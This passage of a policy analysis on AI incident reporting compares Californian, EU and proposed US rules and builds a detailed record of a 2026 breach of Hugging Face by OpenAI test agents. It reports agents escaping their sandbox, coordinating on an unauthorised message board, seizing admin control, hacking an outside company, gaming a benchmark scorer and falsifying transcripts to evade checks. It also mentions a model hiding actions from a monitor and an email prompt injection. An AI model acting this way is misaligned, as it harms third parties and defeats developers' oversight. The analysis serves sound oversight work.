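| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far | Probably an incident | Reportable within five days | Not reportable | Reportable |
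| During internal coding work, a model hides its actions from the company's monitor | Hazard | Not reportable unless harm follows | Reportable if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable |
| A test shows that a model could speed up attacks on power grids | Arguably a hazard | Not reportable; belongs in the Model Report | Not reportable | Reportable |

California requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to an injury, which is hard to defend. By the time someone is injured, the state has lost the chance to warn likely targets. The duty to report also depends on what the thief does next, which the developer may never find out.

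The deception clause is the only part of California's definition that doesn't require harm. Its exemption for tests designed to bring out deception is sensible, because otherwise the company that tested hardest would file the most reports. But it doesn't cover deception in other tests, such as a coding exercise in which the model hides a forbidden shortcut. The developer then has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes, and two companies could read the same transcript and disagree.

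Definitions also differ in whether they cover events before a model's release. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both began in tests. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal interprets the European duties as applying throughout a model's life cycle. California's form includes a question on whether an incident involved internal use, so the state evidently expects some such reports. But according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold. The brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Covering these stages would add little on its own if an incident still had to cause an injury to be reportable.

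### Dangerous capabilities are not incidents

The Moran bill treats dangerous capabilities the same way as security breaches and safety incidents, according to the congressman's office in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. A model's ability to speed up attacks on power grids would have to be reported within seven days, even if the model had never been used in one. In the most serious cases the Department of Commerce would then have 48 hours to inform Congress, according to PYMNTS.

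Quick notice of such a finding could give staff who defend power grids extra months to prepare. The EU's Model Report and California's transparency report arrive around the time of release, and a company may use a model internally for months before that.

Report counts are hard to interpret when they combine incidents with capability findings. An incident has a date and usually a place, but a capability lasts as long as the model does and is discovered when somebody tests for it. A developer that finds the same ability in five successive checkpoints could file one report or five. If the national total doubled in a year, there could have been twice as many incidents or twice as many tests.

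Congress could avoid this and keep the seven-day deadline by creating a separate form for reporting capabilities. This capability notice would contain the test record described earlier, including the checkpoint, harness and elicitation. If the model later caused an incident, the incident report would cite the notice. The regulator could then check whether the company had known about the capability and what it had done before the incident.

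### Should the law require reports of near misses?

Dixon and Frase would make near misses reportable by law. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a stop sign when the junction happens to be empty. Such a near miss has the same causes as a collision, so it is just as useful for finding the fault. It can also reveal what prevented the harm. In the visa case, as far as the public account shows, harm was avoided because the State Department did not process the applications, which Anthropic could not have counted on, and not because a safeguard at Anthropic worked.

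Dixon and Frase separate near misses from hazards, which the OECD groups together. They define a hazard as an unsafe condition, such as the release of an untested system, that has not yet led to any event. They would keep hazard reporting voluntary because the number of hazards could overwhelm a mandatory system. GovAI also wants near misses in mandatory schemes, with independent investigations of the more serious ones. It notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

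The main case against mandatory reporting comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would have to file the reports. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses and other early warnings. It makes three arguments. First, a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials would miss the important ones. Second, companies would interpret a vague term differently, so their figures couldn't be compared. Third, companies would tell one another less if anything they shared could trigger a legal duty to report.

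The EU code's definition of a near miss is vague. It covers any situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which might include almost any refused request for malware. In the earlier example of two developers, developer B's safeguards stopped 980 harmful attempts in a year, and reporting each one individually would waste everyone's time.

Voluntary sharing also has gaps. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and "capabilities of concern". The visa applications don't clearly fit any of these categories, since no attacker was involved and the model's ability to fill in a form was not alarming. So far the members share information with one another, and the Forum is still working on arrangements with governments. The Forum says that the first year led to concrete improvements in safety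 and security, but gives no figures that outsiders could check. The three US agencies that published practices for agent incidents in October 2026 now offer voluntary channels for reporting near misses, which may cover events that the Forum's agreement leaves out.

A narrower legal trigger could meet most of the Forum's objections. The law could require an individual report whenever a model acts on a computer system outside the company without the owner's permission, whether or not harm follows. Such an act is observable, much like the hard braking that California now records for self-driving cars, and the system's owner can often confirm it. This trigger would cover the visa applications but not the 980 attempts that B's own safeguards stopped, which B could report as a quarterly total along with the number of runs. Reporting of unsafe conditions and odd behaviour that never left the test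 machine could stay voluntary.

This rule would exclude some important near misses inside a company, such as a model that almost copied its own weights to another server. A regulator could add a short list of internal events of that severity. The list would need revision as new failures appeared, but companies would at least know which internal events to report.

### Open models and small agent builders

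Most of the rules discussed so far apply to a few companies with very large models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this leaves out some of the riskiest uses of AI. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

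A training-compute threshold misses this kind of risk because the risk depends on what the model can access as well as its size. A weaker model with access to a company's bank account could do more damage than a stronger one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would therefore base the duty on an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it operates.

They would also spread the duty to report along the supply chain. Once someone has downloaded an open model, its original developer can't see what happens to it. No one party could complete a full report, because the person who runs the agent has the logs, the company that built the agent knows its tools and instructions, and the model's developer knows how it trained the model.

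A two-person firm that sells a booking agent can't carry out a forensic investigation in 15 days. Small builders could instead use something like the short form that Dixon and Frase suggest for ordinary citizens, which covers what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances. The regulator could then ask for more if the case seemed serious. A criminal who releases a worm won't report it, so reports from victims would be the main source of information on criminals. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, and the EU code directs signatories to make reporting easier for users and for firms that build on their models.

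### What the existing templates cover

California requires the least information in a report. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, the state's reporting mechanism must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could complete a report without naming the model checkpoint or mentioning any safeguards.

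The European Commission published its incident reporting template for general-purpose models in November 2025. It follows the nine items in the EU code: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, its recommendations to the authorities, a root cause analysis, and related patterns such as near misses. The root cause analysis must describe the inputs, the model's outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The template is much better than California's form, but act legal points out that it has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

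The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), covers AI in sensitive uses and has a field for the type of report. It also has separate fields for when the incident happened, when somebody detected it and when the company realised it had to report it.

The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and is longer than either form. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission (2025) says it wants to align with this framework wherever possible. Dixon and Frase chose a shorter list of nine components, each with several elements, after comparing 12 existing databases and documents. None of the 12 covered everything on their list, and most held little technical detail because they relied on news reports. Their list adds the safeguards that were in place before the event and several measures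 of severity, such as how long the harm lasted and whether it was reversible.

The largest gap is exposure, meaning the amount of use behind an incident. Dixon and Frase include an "exposed population size", but by this they mean the number of people harmed. The Commission's nine items and California's four omit exposure. In the visa case, one application went out in May and 19 in August. If Anthropic ran the task 50 times in May and 950 times in August, the rate was 2% in both months and the model had not become more likely to send one. If it ran the task 50 times in each month, the rate rose from 2% to 38%, and something about the model or the test had changed.

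A report may also not show how many events it covers. The EU code lets companies add several similar incidents to the report on the first one. This saves paperwork, but a regulator that counted reports would record the 20 visa applications as one incident.

The table combines the useful parts of these templates and fills the gaps. "EU" means the code and the template for general-purpose models.

| Field | Kind of data | When to supply it | Existing requirement |
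|---|---|---|---|
| Reference number and status of the report | Administrative | Every report | EU draft form for high-risk systems |
| Start and end of the event | Event and harm | First report | EU; California requires one date |
| Dates of detection and of realising that a report was due | Conduct | First report | EU draft form for high-risk systems |
| What happened, in order | Event and harm | First report, corrected later | EU; California in brief |
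| Number of separate events covered | Event and harm | First report, corrected later | None |
| Victims, type of harm and severity | Event and harm | First report, revised later | EU, for harm and victims |
| Exact checkpoint and settings | System | First report | EU requires the model |
| Training, test, internal use or public use | Conduct | First report | California, for internal use |
| Tools, network access and permissions | Conduct | First report | Not by name |
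| Response so far, with times | Conduct | First report, then updates | EU, without times |
| Runs, users and hours of the same activity | Exposure | First update | None |
| Inputs, outputs, actions and visible reasoning | System | First update, in redacted form | EU, in the final report |
| Safeguards in place, and which held or failed | Conduct | Final report | EU, for failures |
| Causes, with system and conduct separated | System and conduct | Final report | EU, without the separation |
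| Result of rerunning the event | System | Final report | None |
| Related near misses | System and conduct | Final report | EU |

### Finding the cause

The code's phrase "root cause analysis" leaves open how to do one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a method based on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. They look for three kinds of cause:

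- System factors come from the way developers built the agent, including its training data, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools).
- Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an unclear request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a suitable action or to carry that action out.

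The term "cognitive" is a label for visible failures. Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents think like people.

The method produces several hypotheses about the visa case. Training may have rewarded the model for completing forms by any available route, which would be a system factor. The broken practice form and the open connection to the live website were contextual factors. The possible cognitive errors are that the model failed to recognise that the second form was real, or that it recognised this and submitted the form anyway. Clearer warnings might fix the first error but would do little about the second.

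The model's written reasoning could help tell the two apart, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision. Rerunning the incident would give better evidence. Investigators could put the same checkpoint in a simulation, clearly label the second form as real in half of the runs, and see how often the model still submitted it. Repeated runs would also measure the model's propensity for the behavior, which a single incident can't do.

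Investigators outside the company that developed an AI system usually can't determine why it failed. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, but the public advisories did not explain why the assistant had complied. Ezell and colleagues could say only that it either mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised that they weren't and obeyed anyway. To find out which, they would have needed the activity logs, the assistant's reasoning and a description of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

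Their three categories don't match the two records kept on a developer. For example, an open connection to a live government website is part of the agent's context, but somebody at the company also decided to leave it open. The final report should therefore mark each cause as a property of the model, a decision by the company, or both.

### Deadlines, and incidents found late

The EU code's deadline for an initial report depends on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The initial report contains seven of the nine items, leaving out the root cause analysis and related patterns. If a signatory doesn't yet know something, it says so. After the initial report, it sends an update at least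 every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's 15-day reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The Moran bill would require updates as new information appears.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. The European sequence avoids this by asking for the cause later. But the final report is due only after the incident is resolved, and the code doesn't count an incident as resolved until the company has adopted corrective measures. A company that is slow to fix a problem can therefore delay its final report indefinitely, as long as it keeps sending updates. Requiring a provisional account of the cause by a fixed deadline, such as six months, would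 close this gap.

A company also can't report an incident before it has noticed it. The full delay has three parts:

Total delay = time to detect + time to recognise that a report is due + time to file

The European deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and California's run from when the company discovers the incident. Neither limits how long detection can take, so a company with poor monitoring could take months to notice an incident and still report on time.

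In the visa case, Anthropic told the public about the May application in October, at least four months later. Those dates alone don't show whether Anthropic found the application quickly but was slow to disclose it, or found it late because its monitoring was poor. The difference matters because if somebody had noticed the May application within days and cut the test off from the live site, the other 19 would probably not have happened.

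Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. So when a new kind of incident comes to light, a regulator could ask every frontier developer to search its logs for similar incidents by a set date. Each developer would have to reply, even if it found nothing, and state how many runs it had searched.

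A developer may also learn of an incident late because the hacked company can't tell whose agent attacked it. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. A victim that could identify the developer could start the developer's reporting clock by telling it what had happened.

### Which logs to keep

Past runs can be searched only if their logs still exist. The EU code requires signatories to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years. This helps only after someone has noticed an incident, and by then the company may have deleted the record of what happened. According to act legal, the Commission considers it essential to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because evidence is easily lost or overwritten. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve.

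Ezell and colleagues list in detail what a report should include by default and what a developer should keep for investigators who request it.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted or non-sensitive parts of the log | Full inputs and outputs of every component, including instructions, retrieved web pages, reasoning and actions, with times and anonymised user numbers |
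| System | Exact versions, non-sensitive settings such as random seeds, and links to public documents | Training methods, test results, safeguards and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with it, how it gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

For serious incidents they would also give investigators secure access to the model itself, so that they could reconstruct the event.

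It is harder to decide how long to keep full logs. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy in 2025, which was to store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage rules. Under a 30-day limit, the record of the May application in the visa test would have disappeared by the end of June unless someone had noticed it. The policy was not written for internal tests, so Anthropic may well have kept the logs from the visa test longer.

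How long companies keep logs should depend on how long incidents take to detect. Suppose incidents take 45 days to detect on average and the delays follow an exponential distribution, which has many short delays and a few very long ones. The share of incidents still undetected after t days is e^(−t/45). A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would lose the evidence for about 51% of incidents before it noticed them, compared with about 2% if it kept logs for 180 days.

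However, companies can't set the retention period based only on how long they took to find past incidents. A developer that deletes all its logs after 30 days will rarely find an incident older than that, so its records will make its monitoring look faster than it is. The company could get a better estimate by keeping a sample of logs for a year and searching it again with newer methods.

Keeping logs longer takes more storage and reduces the privacy of users whose messages they contain. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles risky tasks or has powerful tools, such as access to a user's accounts. Internal tests raise fewer privacy concerns because they usually involve no customers, and both the visa applications and the Hugging Face breach came from tests. A sensible minimum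 might be to keep logs of every action an internal agent takes on an outside network for a year, even if the company deletes other logs sooner.

### Liability and confidentiality

Companies may stay silent because a candid report could help somebody sue them. Suppose an incident would cost a company L in lawsuits and fines if it became known, and there is a probability p that it will become known without a report. The penalty for failing to report is F. A safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects companies that report, removes a share s of the cost L. If the company considers only money, it will report when

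(1 − s)L < p(L + F)

If disclosure of an incident would cost a developer $10 million and an unreported incident had a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper without a safe harbour. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low. The Moran bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would allow up to $2 million per violation and treat each further day as a separate offence, so the penalty could reach $40 million after 20 days. If a safe harbour removed 80% of the cost of disclosure for developers that report, reporting would cost $2 million and silence would cost an expected $2.2 million under SB 53, so its maximum penalty would be just enough.

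If staff, victims and outside evaluators raised the chance of discovery to 60%, a penalty of about $6.7 million would be enough without any safe harbour. Whistleblower protection and reliable attribution can therefore partly replace large fines. The calculation leaves out reputation, which could make a company more or less likely to report, and some people's willingness to report a danger because they think it is right.

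A reasonable compromise would be a safe harbour that reduces regulatory fines and bars the use of the report as evidence in court, but leaves victims free to sue. Cancelling victims' claims would deny them compensation in order to get information for the regulator. Only keeping the report out of court would be fairer, but it would remove less of the company's financial cost of reporting, since victims could still prove their case with other evidence. The company should lose the protection if it reported late, deleted relevant logs or knowingly left out important facts.

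GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI developers need before they will report incidents. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues describe a kind of bond that developers pay in advance and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. This could work for large developers but might exclude smaller ones that can't afford it.

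The European Commission offers weaker reassurance by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. The safe harbour described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) only lets companies choose to follow an approved federal standard, and does not protect them from the consequences of a candid report.

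Confidentiality encourages candour too, but it can stop other developers from learning about a danger. GovAI criticises the EU regime for not requiring developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. A regulator could keep the full report confidential and still send other developers a short, anonymous bulletin within days. In the visa case, the regulator would only need to tell them that a model that couldn't load a practice form had found and submitted the real one, and that companies should block test machines from the live websites their tasks imitate.

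## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a worked record

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The published accounts are detailed enough to fill in most of an incident record, and they also show which fields stay empty even after an unusually open response.

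Hugging Face, the victim, published its account in *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI, the developer, published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, on the same day, a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research.

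The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string, which proves that it succeeded. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

### Timeline

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal OpenAI service, which becomes an unauthorised message board |
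| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an OpenAI team observes some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board and an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Agent activity knocks out the service; OpenAI finds that agents had taken administrator control of it, rebuilds it and resumes cyber evaluations |
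| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own network prompts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
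| 5 August | OpenAI describes the message board at the Black Hat security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its reports, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Even OpenAI's own documents give different dates for the rebuilding of the internal service. The timeline in its blog post puts it on 8 July, while its technical report has the rebuilt service online early on 6 July. The new defences lasted about 47 hours by the technical report's times, but less than a day by the blog post's.

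### The system record

In the tables below, "known" means somebody with direct access has published the information and nobody has contradicted it. "Disputed" means published accounts differ. "Unpublished" means the information is in neither Hugging Face's July disclosure nor the August reports.

| Field | Entry | Status | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents involved) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Disputed | Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI |
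| Training of the research model | Trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents | Known | OpenAI |
| Safeguards switched off | Cyber classifiers, the instructions used in public products, automatic review of risky actions | Known | OpenAI |
| Impossible tasks | 22% or 30–40% of the benchmark | Disputed | OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents launched | "Tens of thousands"; exact number and split by model missing | Unpublished | None |
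| Agents on the message board | About 1,200, which sent over 70,000 messages and files | Known | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents in the attack | About 700 | Known | Wijk and colleagues |
| Motive | To steal answers, or to learn how the scorer worked | Disputed | All parties |
| Concealment | Agents falsified parts of their own transcripts | Disputed | Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI |

It is alarming that 700 agents joined the attack, but the rate depends on how many agents OpenAI launched. It would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 and less than 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Similarly, the research model accounted for 95% of the attackers, but it may also have accounted for most of the runs, so the figure does not show that it was more prone to attack than Sol.

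KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report of three models. A third model took part in a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which may explain the difference.

#### Impossible tasks

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks helped drive the behaviour, though the difference may be partly because agents spend longer on hard tasks.

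According to Redwood Research, ExploitGym's creators estimate that agents can't exploit 30–40% of the target programs in the intended way, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks. Either that estimate is too high or models had received credit for 70 to 160 tasks that they solved another way. OpenAI's scorer would not have detected this, because it checked only the retrieved string. ExploitGym scores from before the breach may therefore overstate how well models perform the intended task.

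#### Motive and concealment

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Fortune (2026) drew a similar conclusion from Hugging Face's own post-mortem. Wijk and colleagues disagree, having found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct strings, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer.

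The agents' motive matters for prevention. Giving them an acceptable way to report a broken task might have stopped them, and OpenAI now trains for this. Guarding the answers better would not have stopped them, because they already had the answers.

The same false belief led agents to tamper with their transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators reviewed contained falsified entries, all of them small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right if the investigators' transcripts came from a different log, but the two reports do not reconcile them.

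#### How solid the evidence is

The counts of agents and messages are better supported than the stories about individual agents. To check for gaps in their transcripts, the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. But the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

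OpenAI's main result on propensity needs more detail. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with the harness and instructions of OpenAI's public products. That could mean a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. The technical report calls the experiments preliminary and identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage but as Codex's, OpenAI's coding tool, in another.

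### The developer record

| Field | Entry | Status | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | An isolated environment that OpenAI had tested; agents got past it in May and again in July | Known | OpenAI |
| Monitoring of these runs | Security alerts only; no monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | Known | OpenAI |
| Monitoring elsewhere | "Many" frontier training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding; percentages missing | Unpublished | None |
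| Early warnings | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Known | OpenAI |
| Reasons for not stopping the runs | Missing | Unpublished | None |
| Time to detection | Eight days from the first break-in to the alert of 19 July | Known | OpenAI |
| Response | Blocked ExploitGym on 20 July; stopped all use of the research model on 25 July; shut down a last related checkpoint on 29 July | Known | OpenAI |
| Later changes | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, new training against cheating, clearer rules on who can stop a run | Known | OpenAI |
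| Completion dates and test results for those changes | Mostly missing | Unpublished | None |

The eight days to detection understate the problem, because an OpenAI team had seen both the message board and the unauthorised internet access about six weeks before the break-in. Responders had connected the board to ExploitGym two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some should have triggered an earlier response.

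Most of the delay therefore came between seeing the behaviour and recognising how serious it was. Once OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. A regulator that measured only the time from that link to disclosure would rate OpenAI very highly.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is useful evidence that the monitoring works, but OpenAI used hindsight to tune its retrospective monitors to this kind of behaviour, and does not say how much of that tuning the deployed system shares. A monitor may do much worse on an incident that its designers have never seen. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they investigated one and let the run continue.

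The technical report lists remedies under the heading "Changes made", though several are unfinished. For example, OpenAI "is developing" tools to halt evaluations across the company and is still working on automatic shutdown for when nobody answers an alert. An incident record should list these as commitments until OpenAI gives a completion date.

### The event record

| Field | Entry | Status | Supplied by |
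|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to Hugging Face | Agents ran commands on 41 production workers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories | Known | OpenAI |
| Harm to Hugging Face's users | Agents read rows of private datasets and took a private file from a user's account | Known | OpenAI |
| Public models and datasets | No evidence of tampering | Known | Hugging Face |
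| Other victims | Four accounts on four other services, not all of them named | Known | OpenAI |
| Harm to OpenAI | Agents gained administrator control of a research cluster; no effect on customer data | Known | OpenAI |
| Financial cost | Missing | Unpublished | None |
| Causes in the model | Cheating, persistence on hopeless tasks, unauthorised communication, adopting other agents' goals | Known | OpenAI |
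| Causes in OpenAI's conduct | Missing safeguards, weak isolation, poor escalation of warnings | Known | OpenAI |

Hugging Face's first account, five days after the attack began, mentioned only a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still finding out whether customer data was affected. OpenAI, which held the attackers' logs, gave a fuller account six weeks later. A reporting form that accepted no updates after the victim's first report would have recorded a much smaller incident.

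Responsibility for the behaviour is hard to divide between the model and OpenAI. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of it. The model now has this tendency because of tasks and rewards that OpenAI chose, so the record should attribute the behaviour to both. It should also note that this explanation is OpenAI's own and that the outside investigators did not examine training.

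Some agents refused to take part. One saw that others were attacking Hugging Face, called it clearly unethical and left. Another paused because it doubted that the attack was authorised, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". These cases suggest that many agents could recognise the limits of their task, so stating the rules more clearly might not have been enough.

### Why California did not require a report

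At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, the state office that receives SB 53 reports, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local quotes no detailed reasoning from Snow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a July analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, applies the law's definition to the breach and shows how the state could have reached that view.

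Three of SB 53's four categories, including loss of control, require harm that did not occur in this breach. The fourth, on deception, covers only events that meet all three of its conditions.

One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The August reports, published 16 days after the hearing, showed that some had. OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than automatic graders, but a grader is also one of the developer's controls. The case that the breach meets this condition is therefore stronger than it was when Snow spoke.

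The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's contrary reading is more convincing, because ExploitGym tests hacking on assigned targets and was not designed to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

The remaining condition, that the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the breach, which caused no injuries and limited financial harm, far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage described in the law. But the condition concerns what an event demonstrates about risk, so an event that did modest damage could still meet it. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control. The state's conclusion is defensible, but another official could have reached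 the opposite one from the same evidence.

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The laws in New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, so they have the same gap.

California may still have learned something from the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send it. OpenAI said in July that it would review the incident under its own safety framework. If that review included an assessment of catastrophic risk, OpenAI should have sent the state a summary.

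### The notice to the EU, and what nobody has answered

According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI does not give the date or contents of the notice. The notice was due by 25 July if the EU code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The final report must explain the causes, but GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, so the AI Office might have only OpenAI's explanation.

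Arnold and Llerena drew up a list of questions that policymakers would need answered about the breach. The August reports deal with many of them, including the agents' instructions, the safeguards that were off, and the time OpenAI took to detect the attack. Several important questions remain:

- Who knew about the warnings in May and June, and who decided to resume the evaluations on 7 July?
- Did OpenAI's training cause the behaviour in the way the company believes?
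- Would the agents have done something more harmful in other circumstances?
- How many similar incidents had there been?
- Do the new controls work?

These gaps follow largely from the terms of the outside investigation. OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warnings and most of the later attack on its own network. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it removed some detail about how the research model was trained and used.

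Within those limits, OpenAI was generous and invited the investigators back twice. Their time on site grew from two days to six, and the number of transcripts they could study grew from about 285 to 1,300. They took no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

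The question about similar incidents is especially pressing. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The technical report also describes agents using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials during unrelated work in May.

### What to change, and the worry about candour

Arnold and Llerena conclude that SB 53 requires developers to know too much before they report. A company may need weeks to establish whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased, and those findings should result from the reporting process. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change the public's or government's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability and security failures would all qualify, even if they caused no harm. In return, the first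 report could be a simple notice, with the details due after the company has contained the event.

Their test is flexible but depends on judgment. The staff who let the run continue on 27 June might also have decided that nobody would learn anything new from the message board. A simpler trigger, such as any unauthorised action on an outside system, would have applied by 13 May, when an agent used a stranger's exposed credentials to search Hugging Face for a file. That was 59 days before the break-in. OpenAI would still have had to notice the action, so the reporting duty needs to be backed by monitoring.

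Like GovAI, Arnold and Llerena want reporting to cover internal use and want regulators to see more than the company chooses to provide, so they would give agencies investigative powers. GovAI would also require developers to file plans to fix the failures and have someone check that the developers carried out those plans. That would address a clear weakness in the Hugging Face case, where METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover OpenAI's plan of action. Arnold and Llerena add that agencies must be free to share what they learn, and criticise state laws that restrict sharing information about internal use.

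Stricter duties could, however, make companies less candid. Wijk and colleagues felt a similar pressure because they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They acknowledge that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A compulsory investigation could produce shorter answers, vetted by lawyers, instead of the open conversations that nine OpenAI researchers had with the team. Developers also face legal risk. California's attorney general opened an investigation into the breach, and Merken and Scarcella note that federal prosecutors could argue that a developer recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime.

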